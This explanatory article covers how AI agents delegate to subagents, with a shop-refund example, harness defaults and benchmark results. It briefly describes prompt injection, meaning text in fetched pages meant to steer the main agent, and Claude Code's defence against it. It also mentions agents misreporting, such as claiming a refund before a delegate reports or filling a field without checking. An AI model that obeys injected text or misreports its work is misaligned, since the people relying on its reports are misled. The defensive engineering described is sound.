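# Subagent Delegation in AI Agents: Call-and-Return, Handoff, Fork and Persistent Models

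## What happens when one AI agent delegates to another?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step in a loop until it has finished its task. In subagent delegation, one agent (the invoker) passes part of its work to another (the delegate, or subagent). For example, programming assistants delegate searches through large codebases, and customer-service systems pass queries from a general agent to a specialist.

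Four models of delegation are common. In call-and-return, the delegate does one task and reports back to the invoker. In a handoff, the delegate takes over the conversation or the task. A fork is a delegate that starts with a copy of the invoker's context, meaning all the text in the model's input at that moment. A persistent subagent keeps its history after a task and can take on more work later.

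### The agent loop and its context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and control then returns to the user.

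Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. (Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.) Claude asks to run the test suite and gets three failures. It then asks to read the file and its tests. Next it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth response is plain text reporting the fix, which ends the loop.

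The model only produces text, some of which requests actions, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries them out. In Anthropic's usage, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness also enforces permissions. When it refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and usually tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. Harnesses differ a great deal. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that they gave the model between 0 and 37 tools.

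The context is all the text the model has at one step: instructions, conversation and tool results. In Codex, the harness resends the full history with every request, so each step makes all later requests longer. Suppose each of ten steps adds 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The tenth request then contains 50,000 tokens, and the ten requests together contain 275,000. This total grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the computation through prompt caching, which reuses earlier work wherever the start of a new prompt exactly matches that of an old one. Bolin writes that with good cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows only linearly.

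Caching does not reduce the size of the context. Every model has a context window, which limits the combined input and output tokens in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Quality may decline well before then. Anthropic describes this decline as gradual: models remain capable with long contexts but may become less precise at finding information and reasoning across distant passages. The effect is popularly called "context rot". The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* traces it to the design of transformer models, in which every token relates to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relationships.

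A harness can free space in the context by compacting the conversation, which means replacing older messages with a summary. Specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Delegation instead keeps much of the material from entering the invoker's context.

### A delegation, step by step

In the simplest case, the invoker delegates through an ordinary tool call. It describes the task in words and names the kind of agent that should do it. The harness then starts a second loop with its own context, instructions and tools. The delegate takes as many steps as it needs, and the harness returns the delegate's last message to the invoker as the tool's result. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) compares this to reading a file, because the two calls look the same to the invoker. In its example, the invoker asks a security reviewer to examine a proposed code change and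 receives two findings: a missing check on a login token and a badly configured cookie. The files the reviewer searched stay in the reviewer's context.

Isolation also limits what the delegate can see. According to Anthropic, a fresh delegate in Claude Code does not see the invoker's conversation or the files the invoker has already read. It has only its standing instructions, some general information about the project, and the task message the invoker wrote. If the invoker leaves out something important, the delegate has to find it again or do without.

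### Why agents delegate

The usual reason to delegate is to keep bulky work out of the invoker's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase, who keeps running into side tasks such as finding out how an existing service handles logins or whether there is already a shared function for formatting dates. Each answer is a sentence or two, but finding it may mean reading dozens of files, and in a single agent all of that text would stay in the context for the rest of the session. A test suite that prints thousands of lines is similar, since the invoker needs only the failures.

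Delegates can also work at the same time. An invoker that has to understand the login, database and interface modules of a program can send one delegate to each and combine what they find. This works best when no delegate needs another's findings. However, every delegate uses its own tokens, and a dozen long reports arriving together can fill the invoker's context, which delegation was supposed to protect.

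Another reason to delegate is specialisation. A delegate can have instructions written for one kind of job and run on a smaller, cheaper model than its invoker. A related reason is to limit what an agent can do. The sample subagent in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* suggests improvements to code, but its three tools are for reading and searching, not editing. This limit is firmer than an instruction not to edit, because the harness enforces it whatever the model writes.

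The companies that build these systems also advise limiting delegation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with one agent and adding specialists only where they bring a material benefit, such as separate policies or clearer instructions. OpenAI says that splitting the work too early adds prompts to maintain and points where someone must approve an action, without necessarily improving the work. Anthropic recommends keeping a task in the main conversation when it needs frequent back-and-forth, when planning and implementation share a lot of context, or when the change is small. Both companies present this as practical guidance and give no measurements to support it.

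### Four design choices and four models

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that the shop charged her twice for one order. The support agent can look up orders and answer questions. A separate billing agent has the tools to inspect card charges and issue refunds. OpenAI gives a similar example, with a triage agent in front of a billing agent and a refund agent. Anyone can type into the support agent's chat, but because that agent has no payment tools, a message that tricks it can at most make it ask for a refund.

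Once the billing agent has the case, either the support agent keeps control of the conversation with the customer or the billing agent takes over. The system's builder has to decide which. OpenAI puts this choice first, framing it as who owns the final answer to the user.

The builder must also decide what information the billing agent starts with. The support agent could write a short brief asking it to check two charges on the order and refund one. This keeps the billing agent's context small but leaves out anything the support agent judged unimportant. If the customer mentioned in passing that her bank had already reversed one charge, and the brief omits this, the billing agent may repay her a second time. Passing on the whole conversation avoids that particular mistake but uses more tokens.

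The billing agent could stop after this one case, or it could stay available and keep its history, so it has the details if she writes again tomorrow.

Finally, the delegate's result goes either to the support agent as a report or straight to the customer. The destination often depends on which agent has control, but not always. For example, in some configurations of Claude Code, a background subagent reports to the main conversation if it outlasts the subagent that started it.

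The table gives the typical answers for each model.

| Model | Who has control afterwards | What the delegate knows at the start | When it ends | Where its result goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return | The invoker | Its own instructions and the task message | After one task | To the invoker, as a report |
| Handoff | The delegate | Usually the conversation so far, sometimes a filtered version | When the conversation ends or it hands off in turn | To the user |
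| Fork | The invoker | A copy of the invoker's context | After one task | To the invoker, as a report |
| Persistent subagent | The invoker, which can send further work | The task message at first, and its own history for later tasks | When something stops it, sometimes after its invoker has ended | To the invoker, as a message after each task |

Under call-and-return, the support agent asks the billing agent to check the charges. The billing agent finds a duplicate, refunds it and reports back, and the support agent tells the customer. With a handoff, the billing agent takes over the chat and writes to her directly. With a fork, the support agent starts a copy of itself that has already read her complaint, and the copy searches the order records and sends back one report. With a persistent subagent, the support agent sends her case to a billing agent that has been running since her last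 complaint and still has that exchange in its context.

A fork fits this case badly. In Claude Code, a fork receives the same tools as its parent, so a copy of the support agent would have no payment tools and the billing agent would still be needed. Forking avoids having to explain the background, but it gives up the separation of tools that was the reason for having a billing agent.

Handoffs have a different drawback. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Management Agents*, considers them natural for customer service, where a case moves from triage to billing to escalation, but says the original agent loses track of the conversation once it has handed it over. If the customer also wants to change her delivery address, the billing agent must either handle that request or send her back.

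### Why the four names overlap

Each of the four names describes a different property. "Fork" describes the subagent's starting context, "persistent" its lifetime, "handoff" who owns the task, and "call-and-return" the path that control takes. A system's designer has to decide all four, so more than one name can apply to the same system.

A fork in Claude Code combines two of these models. It is a fork because it starts with the parent's entire conversation, and it is call-and-return because it runs in the background while the parent keeps working, then returns a single final result. Most other Claude Code subagents start fresh, do one task and report back, which is plain call-and-return. Claude can later resume many of them by an identifier, with their full history of tool calls and results, and a subagent that receives a second task this way has become persistent. The shop could likewise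 hand the customer over to a long-lived billing agent, which would be a handoff to a persistent subagent.

Research on the security of multi-agent systems also treats these properties as separate settings. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) presents a formal model in which every subagent has three attributes. It inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. It is either one-time or persistent. It is also either session-based, holding a continuing exchange with a user or a parent agent, or task-oriented, doing a discrete piece of work and returning the output. The only constraint is that a session-based agent must be persistent, which leaves nine possible combinations (three kinds of memory times three permitted pairs of the other two attributes). The model has no separate setting for handoff, and the closest equivalent is a permission to talk directly to the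 user.

Other published classifications use different categories. Schmid's, from May 2026, has four patterns, ordered by how much control the main agent has over the subagent's lifecycle. In the "inline tool" pattern, the main agent makes one call, gets one result, and can't follow up or cancel. In "fan-out", it starts several subagents and collects their results with a separate waiting tool. In an "agent pool", it keeps long-lived subagents, sends them messages and can shut them down. In "teams", the subagents also message one another. The number of tools and the ability required of the model increase in this order. The order fits control less well, because the main agent of a team has every tool that the pool provides but sees only what its subagents report back. Inline tool and fan-out are forms of call-and-return, while pools and teams rely on persistent subagents. The classification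 doesn't include handoff or fork.

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of delegation, depending on whether a manager keeps ownership of the reply or a specialist takes it over. Anthropic classifies delegation by who coordinates the work, whether the workers need to talk to each other, and whether they edit the same files. In Anthropic's scheme, a fork is one way to start a subagent, not a separate category.

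## How does call-and-return delegation work?

In call-and-return delegation, the invoker makes an ordinary tool call and receives the delegate's report as the result. The steps are easiest to follow when the delegate runs in the foreground, meaning the invoker waits for the report.

### One call, message by message

Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her $60 twice for order 4417 and that her bank has already reversed one of the payments. The support agent sees both charges on the order and delegates the refund to the billing agent.

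| Step | Message | Context it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer complains of two $60 charges and mentions the bank's reversal | Support agent |
| 2 | The support agent requests a tool call that names the billing agent and contains the task message "Order 4417 shows two charges of $60. Refund the duplicate." | Support agent |
| 3 | The harness opens a new context with the billing agent's instructions, its tools and the task message | Billing agent |
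| 4 | The billing agent requests the list of charges for the order | Billing agent |
| 5 | The payment system returns charges A and B, made 40 seconds apart | Billing agent |
| 6 | The billing agent requests a refund of charge B | Billing agent |
| 7 | The payment system confirms the refund | Billing agent |
| 8 | The billing agent writes its last message: "Charge B was a duplicate. I have refunded $60." | Billing agent, and support agent as the result of the call in step 2 |
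| 9 | The support agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way | Support agent |

The delegation has added only two entries to the support agent's context, the call and the report. The harness does not run the support agent's model between the two.

The customer has now paid nothing for her order, because the bank returned one payment and the shop returned the other. The support agent could not issue refunds itself, and its task message to the billing agent left out the bank's reversal, which the customer had mentioned. The billing agent had no other source for this information, because the message was the only link between the two agents and the reversal had not yet reached the payment system. The support agent still has the customer's remark in its context and may detect the conflict when the billing agent's report arrives, but by then the shop has already issued the refund.

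According to LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, the task message enters the delegate's context as a human message, where a user's request would normally be.

The invoker chooses a delegate by its name and a short description. In Claude Code, these descriptions take up space in the invoker's context whether or not it delegates, and the harness shows a warning when the descriptions of a user's own subagents exceed 15,000 tokens in total. LangChain suggests that a system with more than about ten agents should give the invoker a tool for looking up agents.

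Claude Code also scans the report on its way back, because the delegate may have read web pages or files containing text meant to instruct the main agent. The scan flags passages that imitate Claude Code's own system messages but, according to Anthropic, does not judge whether the content is malicious. The report then arrives under a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user.

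### What a fresh delegate knows

Claude Code now runs most subagents in the background by default, but a fresh subagent starts with the same context whether it runs in the background or the foreground. The table lists that context as Anthropic documented it in November 2026.

| A fresh delegate receives | It does not receive |
|---|---|
| Its own instructions, plus details such as the working directory | Claude Code's own standing instructions |
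| The task message that Claude writes | The conversation so far |
| The project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold its developers' rules for Claude | Files that Claude has already read |
| The full text of any skills (reusable sets of instructions) that its definition names | Skills that Claude has already invoked |
| A snapshot of the code repository's status, taken when the delegate starts | The main conversation's saved memory |
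| The names of other agents it can message, if it has the messaging tool and any agent has a name | The user's chosen output style |

The built-in agents for exploring code and planning skip the CLAUDE.md files and the repository snapshot, which keeps them fast and cheap. If such an agent must follow a project rule, such as ignoring a certain directory, Anthropic advises the user to restate the rule when asking for the delegation. The delegate's own model determines the size of its context window, so a smaller model may also have a smaller window.

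Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the guide to delegation in the company's Hermes agent, has a warning headed "Subagents Know Nothing". A Hermes delegate, like one in Claude Code, receives the project's rule files but not the conversation. The guide's example of a bad task message asks the delegate to "fix the error", which means nothing to an agent that has not seen the error. The good example gives the type of error, the file and line, the cause (one function returns nothing when a web request lacks a certain header), and the project's location and Python version.

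The bad message is easy to write because the writer's own context contains everything the phrase refers to. The delegate can't easily ask what the phrase means. Claude Code removes the tool for questioning the user from every subagent except a fork, and Hermes blocks its equivalent. LangChain, however, lets developers pause a subagent to collect an answer from the user.

Sometimes the missing history is an advantage. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recommends a fresh delegate for reviewing code. An agent that reviews its own change still has its earlier reasoning in context, which makes it easy to agree with that reasoning. A fresh reviewer that receives only the changed lines has no earlier choices to defend. The slides add that a new context helps only when the evidence and the role are well chosen.

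Starting each subagent fresh also uses more tokens. In benchmark runs, Nous Research found that most subagents Hermes started in one-shot sessions were meant to review Hermes's own work. Each had to process its instructions from scratch and read the repository again. Hermes now allows two subagents by default in such sessions.

### What a good task message contains

The same slides list four elements of a task message: objective, output, tools and boundaries. They credit the list to the prompt for Anthropic's multi-agent research system, and report Anthropic's finding that vague requests led subagents to duplicate searches and leave gaps. In the slides' example, the objective is to find out why a PDF schedule is out of date. The delegate must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It may search and read two folders and do a dry run of the build. It must not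 redesign the build system, and it stops after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

The shop's task message could follow the same plan:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Establish whether the shop still owes the customer money for two $60 charges on order 4417. She says her bank has already reversed one. |
| Output | The number of each charge, the amount refunded if any, and anything the records leave open |
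| Tools | The charge records and the refund tool |
| Boundaries | Refund at most $60, and only if the records show that she is still out of pocket. Otherwise stop and report. |

This version prevents the double repayment because the objective now mentions the bank. But none of the four headings is for background facts, so an invoker could fill in all of them and still leave out the reversal. Hermes at least has a place for such facts, in a context field separate from the goal field.

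The tools element is only a request, because the harness's own settings decide which tools the delegate really has.

### Free text or a typed result

By default, the report is free text. LangChain describes a common failure in which the delegate calls tools and reasons its way to an answer but leaves the findings out of its last message, so the invoker learns only that the work is complete. LangChain recommends reminding the delegate, in its instructions, that the invoker sees only the final output.

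A stricter remedy is to specify the form of the result and have software check it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this in Haskell, where the type of a piece of code records both the kind of value it produces and the side effects it may have, such as writing to a file. A developer calls an agent like any other function, and the surrounding code determines what type the answer must have. The model then writes a program, and the system checks the program's type before running it. If the type is wrong, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries again. If the type is right, the system runs the program, and the result becomes the agent's answer.

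The required type can also supply information the prompt left out. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt only tells the agent to parse some text, which might mean extracting a date, a time or a duration. Because the surrounding code sorts the results by year, Haskell infers that each must be a date, and the system tells the model this. The type check also restricts what the agent can do. If the expected answer is a whole number, the system rejects a program that deletes files before returning the number.

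Other harnesses check a result only after the delegate has written it. In Hermes, the invoker can attach a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have. If the answer does not fit the schema, the delegate gets one turn to correct it. If the corrected answer also fails, Hermes returns the raw text, labeled as having failed validation, because the invoker can often still use it and repeating the task might take an hour.

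Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe Volt, a coding agent from their company Voltropy that can start one subagent for every item in a long list. A script usually adds up the answers, so they must all have the same structure. Volt returns each malformed answer to its subagent with an explanation of the error, up to a set number of retries, and then marks the item as failed. Codex had a similar experimental feature in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, each worker had to call a reporting tool exactly once, and the harness recorded an error for any worker that finished without calling it.

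Checking a report's form cannot establish that its content is true. Suppose the shop required a field stating whether the bank had reversed either payment, to be filled in with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The billing agent would have to address the question, which it could skip in the free-text report. But it could still write "no" without having looked, and the harness would accept it. Leaving out "unknown" would be worse, since an agent that had found nothing would have to answer "yes" or "no" anyway. Nous Research advises requiring only the fields that the invoker will read.

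### Delegates that delegate

A delegate that has the delegation tool can start its own delegates. In Anthropic's example, a reviewer sends a separate verifier to check each problem it finds. The shop's billing agent might send a delegate to search a month of bank notices for one reversal.

Nested delegation can create too many agents. Ehrlich and Blackman describe an agent that hands its entire task to a delegate with an identical prompt, which then does the same, and the chain continues without any agent doing the work. Nesting can also multiply agents that are all working. Nous Research calculates that if each agent can run three delegates at once and nesting goes three layers deep, the bottom layer can contain 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 agents. Counting the layers above, one request could have 39 delegates running. With ten delegates per agent, Hermes's default, the bottom layer alone could reach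 1,000.

Most harnesses therefore limit depth by default, though the limits differ widely. The figures for OpenClaw, another agent system, come from its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

| System | Default layers of delegates | Default number at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 in a session |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 open agent threads |
| Hermes | 1 | 10 for each delegating agent |
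| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 for each agent |
| OpenAI's hosted multi-agent service (beta), November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 in the whole tree |

Claude Code's default nesting limit for subagents has changed repeatedly. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) capped chains of subagents at five levels to prevent runaway trees. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that a July release turned nesting off by default and introduced a limit of 20 subagents running at once. By November the default was three layers. When a delegate reaches the nesting limit, the harness withholds the delegation tool, so the delegate must do the work itself. Claude Code does not cap the total number of subagents in a session.

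In the Codex guide, OpenAI advised keeping the depth limit of one unless a task needs recursive delegation. It warned that a higher limit can turn broad instructions to delegate into repeated rounds of new agents, and that the cap on open threads does not remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper nesting. The warning seems to apply to OpenAI's hosted service too, which limits the number of active subagents but not their depth or total number. In June, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them, but by September, according to OpenAI, instructions in a project or a skill could also trigger them.

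### LCM's rule against endless delegation

A depth limit stops a runaway chain only after several agents have passed the task along for nothing, and it also blocks deep nesting that would have been useful. In Volt, Ehrlich and Blackman instead require a subagent to state which part of the work it is delegating and which part it is keeping. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, Volt rejects the call and instructs it to do the work directly.

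Under this rule, the shop's billing agent could delegate the search of the bank notices and keep the refund decision, but it could not delegate the whole job of checking the charges and refunding the duplicate.

The rule has three exemptions:

- The main agent has no invoker above it that might have passed on the same task, so it may delegate everything.
- Read-only agents that explore code have no means of starting subagents, so a chain cannot continue through them.
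- An agent may split its work into independent tasks that run in parallel. Ehrlich and Blackman exempt this because the tasks sit side by side and do not form a chain.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the rule guarantees delegation will end even without a depth limit, since each delegate has strictly less to do than its invoker. This holds only if the work really shrinks each time, but Volt relies on a description that the model writes, and the developers define no measure of how much work a description covers. A subagent could claim to keep "checking the result" and delegate everything else, and its delegate could do the same.

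The exemption for parallel work leaves another gap, because an agent could split a task into two parts that are each nearly as large as the original, and its delegates could split them again. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they used only one benchmark, made up of questions about long texts. Keeping a generous depth limit alongside the rule would have little downside.

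### What the invoker gains and gives up

With call-and-return, the support agent holds the whole conversation and stays responsible for it, deciding which delegate to use and writing the answer to the customer. Delegates' reports all return to one point, so they need to be checked only there. The order of events is also simple because the support agent waits for results. LangChain recommends waiting when the calling agent's next action depends on the result, when tasks must happen in sequence, or when a delegate's failure should hold up the reply.

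The customer sees no reply until the delegate finishes, so a long task holds up the conversation. An invoker can reduce the delay by starting several delegates in one step, but it still has to wait for the slowest.

The invoker also cannot correct a delegate that is going wrong. In the example, the support agent cannot act until after the refund. To intervene earlier, it would need to split the job into two calls, one to investigate the charges and another to issue the refund. The support agent, which knows about the bank's reversal, would then see the investigation report before any money moved. The drawback is that the second call also starts with a fresh context, which the support agent has to fill.

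The invoker sees only a summary of the delegate's work. According to UT Austin's slides, when one agent summarises another's summary, source links, qualifications and open questions are lost first. In a chain three layers deep, the main agent may be reading the third version of a finding. The slides recommend that the delegate save its evidence in a file and return the location, so that every later agent reads the original. They also suggest a short structured receipt listing the claim, the evidence, the commands the delegate ran and any open questions. The invoker can then reject a report that lacks evidence before doing more work based on it.

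## What changes when the invoker does not wait?

In background delegation, the invoker keeps working while the delegate runs, and the report arrives later. The support agent can keep answering the customer while the billing agent checks the charges. The risk is that the support agent tells the customer something the report later contradicts.

### From identifier to report

Suppose another customer sees two charges of $60 for order 5120. One is a temporary hold, meaning that her bank has set the money aside but the shop has not collected it. The hold will lapse in a few days. The support agent sees two identical entries, so it delegates the question in the background.

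| Step | Event | Context it enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for her second $60 back | Support agent |
| 2 | The support agent calls the delegation tool and asks the billing agent to investigate both charges | Support agent |
| 3 | The harness starts the billing agent and immediately returns an identifier, "billing-7", as the result of the call | Support agent |
| 4 | The support agent promises a refund, writes "refund due" in the order's notes and, at the customer's request, changes her delivery address | Support agent |
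| 5 | Meanwhile, the billing agent finds that one charge is only a hold and writes its last message | Billing agent |
| 6 | The harness adds that message to the support agent's context as a notification | Support agent |

A foreground call returns the report. Here the call ends at step 3 and returns only an identifier, which the support agent can use to stop the billing agent or send it a message.

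This is still call-and-return, because the harness delivers the report to the support agent, which remains responsible for the answer, and the billing agent never writes to the customer. The recipient changes only if a nested delegate is still running when the subagent that started it finishes, which can happen in Claude Code's scripted runs. In interactive terminal sessions, a subagent waits for its background delegates before it finishes.

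When a delegate runs in the background, the invoker can also correct it partway through. Anthropic says that a Claude Code subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction, including changes of course. Suppose the customer with order 4417 had mentioned her bank's reversal only in a second message. A support agent that was not waiting could have passed this on before the billing agent issued the refund. But it could not have spotted a mistake in the billing agent's work, since it sees none of it until the report arrives.

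The time saved depends on how much the invoker can do without the subagent's report. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, used a language model to label which earlier steps each step of an agent's run depended on. Runs with less than 25,000 tokens of context averaged 1.3 steps that could run side by side, so on short tasks an invoker usually has little else to do while the subagent works. Runs with more than 100,000 tokens averaged 2.7.

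### Notification or a wait tool

There are two common ways to deliver a background report. With notification, the harness adds the report to the invoker's context as soon as it can after the delegate finishes. The invoker may be in the middle of other work. If it has ended its turn, the harness runs the model again. Claude Code works this way, and marks each notification as an automated event to distinguish it from a user message. If the user asks about the work before the notification arrives, Claude says that the subagent is still running.

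With a wait tool, the invoker chooses when to receive its delegates' reports. It starts the delegates, does whatever it can without them, and then calls the tool, which returns when they have finished. Schmid's "fan-out" pattern uses such a tool. The invoker can read several reports together, but if it calls the tool too early, it still has to wait for the slowest delegate.

An invoker could also check repeatedly whether a delegate has finished, but this is expensive because each check is another model call that reprocesses the whole context. Park and colleagues found that rereading existing context accounted for up to 73% of an agent's cost, even with caching. They estimate that one trivial search in a context of 100,000 tokens can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input. Claude Code's instructions therefore tell the model not to poll for work the harness is already tracking. Notifications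 avoid these checks, but reports that arrive one at a time can still cause more model calls than reports that arrive together.

### Defaults and limits in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code increasingly runs subagents in the background instead of waiting for them. By November 2026, this was the default for every subagent that Claude starts from the main conversation, except a built-in one that fetches web pages.

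A setting called fork mode determines whether Claude can choose to wait, and also lets Claude start forks on its own. While fork mode is on, Claude cannot wait for these subagents in interactive sessions on the user's machine. Fork mode became the default in the terminal with version 2.1.232 and more widely with version 2.1.302. Both changes therefore came between July, when version 2.1.217 limited subagents to 20 at once, and late October, when Park and colleagues recorded version 2.1.309.

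A user who wants Claude to wait can turn fork mode off and ask it to. In scripted runs, Claude can decide for itself to wait. Background subagents, with some exceptions such as forks, have fewer built-in tools than foreground ones. Any approval requests they make appear in the main session.

Codex, by contrast, waited until all the requested results were available and then wrote one combined answer, according to OpenAI's June 2026 guide. A user could still redirect or stop a subagent while it ran. For a list of similar tasks, Codex gave each worker 30 minutes by default, so that one stuck worker could not hold up the others indefinitely.

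Limits on the number of simultaneous delegates matter more when the invoker does not wait, because it can start more delegates at every step instead of one batch at a time. In Claude Code, when 20 subagents are running, an attempt to start another fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. Claude can start more once the number falls. The number can still exceed 20, because a resumed subagent counts toward the limit but isn't blocked by it. Claude Code also doesn't enforce the limit in sessions that use "ultracode", a mode for large multi-agent jobs.

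Codex limits open threads to six. OpenAI's guide describes closing completed threads as a separate action, so a finished subagent may still count towards the limit until Codex closes its thread.

### Four duties when a report arrives late

The billing agent's report on order 5120 reads: "One charge is a temporary hold. The shop has collected $60 once, so no refund is due." But the support agent has already promised the customer a refund, so it now has four duties.

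The support agent must notice the report. Notification makes this easy while the agent is still running. If the customer has left and the conversation has ended, the correction may never reach her.

Next, the support agent must decide whether the report changes anything. The report doesn't mention the promise, because the billing agent never knew about it. Only the support agent can find the conflict, by comparing the report with its own earlier messages. A report can also be out of date when it arrives, as this one would be if the billing agent had looked at the account before the shop collected the second payment.

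Then it must undo only what depended on the old belief. It can delete the "refund due" note, but it can't unsend the promise, so it has to write to the customer and explain the hold. The new delivery address had nothing to do with the refund and should stay as it is.

Finally, the invoker must avoid duplicating the delegate's work. If the customer asks again before the report arrives, the support agent might start a second billing agent with the same task. The shop would then pay for the same search twice, and if both billing agents could issue refunds, it might also refund the customer twice.

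The support agent could have avoided most of this by telling the customer that it was checking the second charge and changing her address in the meantime. Claude Code's instructions to the model take a similar approach. The text that Park and colleagues printed from version 2.1.309 recommends delegating independent work that can run in parallel and side tasks that should not hold up the main one. It also contains the rule "Never fabricate or predict a pending agent's results". Promising a refund before the billing agent reports breaks that rule because it assumes the result.

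Another instruction forbids the model from running a task it has already delegated. These two rules cover duplicated work and premature claims. The delegation tool's description has no advice for when a report contradicts something the invoker has already done.

Park and colleagues did not test the delegation instructions separately, but they compared whole harnesses on 100 programming tasks. A harness with no system prompt and only a command-line tool for its work was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, which could cost twice as much to run. Because that comparison changed all the instructions and tools together, it can't show whether the rules about pending results help.

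### How Async-RBench tests late results

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. Its 200 tasks, adapted from five existing benchmarks, include repairing software, operating desktop programs and coordinating several agents. In each task, a main agent delegates parts of the work to subagents that run at the same time in separate workspaces.

If results arrived as soon as they were ready, the runs would be hard to compare, because a report might arrive before the main agent had done anything the report could contradict. A controller therefore holds each finished result until the task reaches a suitable state, for example until the main agent has received another report or written a certain file. It adds at most one new result to each request to the main agent's model, then gives the agent one to four responses to deal with it before releasing another.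 If the task has not reached the required state within a maximum time, the controller releases the result anyway and records this. The controller never tells the main agent how to respond.

Each task has one result whose handling counts towards the score. The researchers wrote a contract for it in advance, which the agent cannot see. For the refund case, a contract of this kind might look like this:

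| Part of the contract | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Required changes | Correct the promise and delete the "refund due" note |
| Valid work to preserve | Keep the new delivery address |
| Prohibited changes | Do not pay a refund |
| Required checks | Confirm that the order's notes are now correct |
| Final outcome | The customer knows that the shop charged her once, and no refund is pending |

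The first four parts each get a score from 0 to 1, and the process score P is the average of those that apply. The outcome gets a score Q, also from 0 to 1. The Dynamic Replanning Score for the task is 100 × (P + Q) / 2. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra incorporated late requirements into a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. No prohibition applied, so P was the average of the other three parts, 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1 and the score was 83.3.

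The process score penalizes harm even if the agent later repairs it. If the support agent had the $60 paid out and then recovered it, the outcome might still be perfect, but the run would lose all credit for avoiding prohibited changes. When all four process parts apply, that violation takes off only 12.5 points out of 100, which seems low for paying out money by mistake.

Zeng and colleagues record whether the agent completed the whole task separately from this score. An agent can handle a late report well and still fail elsewhere, or pass the final checks after repeating an action it should have taken only once.

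To check the score, Zeng and colleagues compared three kinds of response from the same starting point, using three of the models. Without the late report, the models scored between 3.7 and 16.1, and with it they scored between 19.2 and 39.7. Recovery programs that the researchers wrote for each case scored between 96.4 and 98.8, so the contracts were achievable. In a separate audit of 405 runs, human reviewers agreed with 96.6% of the automatic decisions. The researchers traced every disagreement to a technical fault, fixed the faults and reran the affected runs.

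### Scores and common failures

Zeng and colleagues ran each of nine models three times on every task, using the same model for the main agent and its subagents. They also ran the tasks with batched delivery, in which the main agent receives all the results together once every subagent has stopped. Codex did something close to this in June.

| Model | Replanning score (0–100) | Tasks completed, batched delivery | Tasks completed, one result at a time |
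|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 33.4 | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 29.8 | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 19.2 | 18.3% | 12.3% |

All nine models scored below 50% for handling late results. Average task completion also fell from 29.7% to 26.0% when results arrived one at a time. The drop was small for some models, and part of any gap may come from variation in the subagents' work, since they ran afresh in each mode, but all nine models completed fewer tasks. Eight also used more tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra's main agent used twice as many tokens while its subagents used about the same number, which fits the expectation that the invoker makes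 more model calls when results arrive separately.

The nine models do not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which Park and colleagues were already using in October. Newer models may do better.

The replanning score varied widely between the eight kinds of situation in the benchmark:

| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same report arrives twice | 8.6 |
| A subagent fails or declines its work | 12.2 |
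| A partial result arrives before the complete one | 21.3 |
| An authoritative result arrives after the agent has acted on provisional information | 29.1 |
| Reports support different conclusions | 31.2 |
| An old result arrives after newer information | 40.2 |
| A result changes the scope of the task | 57.5 |
| An important result is late while resources shrink | 60.7 |

The refund case is an example of an authoritative result that arrives late, a situation where the average score was 29.1. The very low score for repeated reports suggests that agents often fail to leave finished work alone. But a run also scores zero if the main agent finishes before the result reaches it, and each situation uses different tasks. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't conclude that preserving valid work is the main difficulty.

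Some recorded runs show why judging a report is hard. In one, an agent had to fix a security flaw in a program after a subagent rewrote the program's version history. According to a later report, the fix passed its tests, but the tests had run on the old history. In another, scanners gave conflicting reports about whether a code repository still contained a secret. Both reports were correct because the scanners had searched different parts of the repository.

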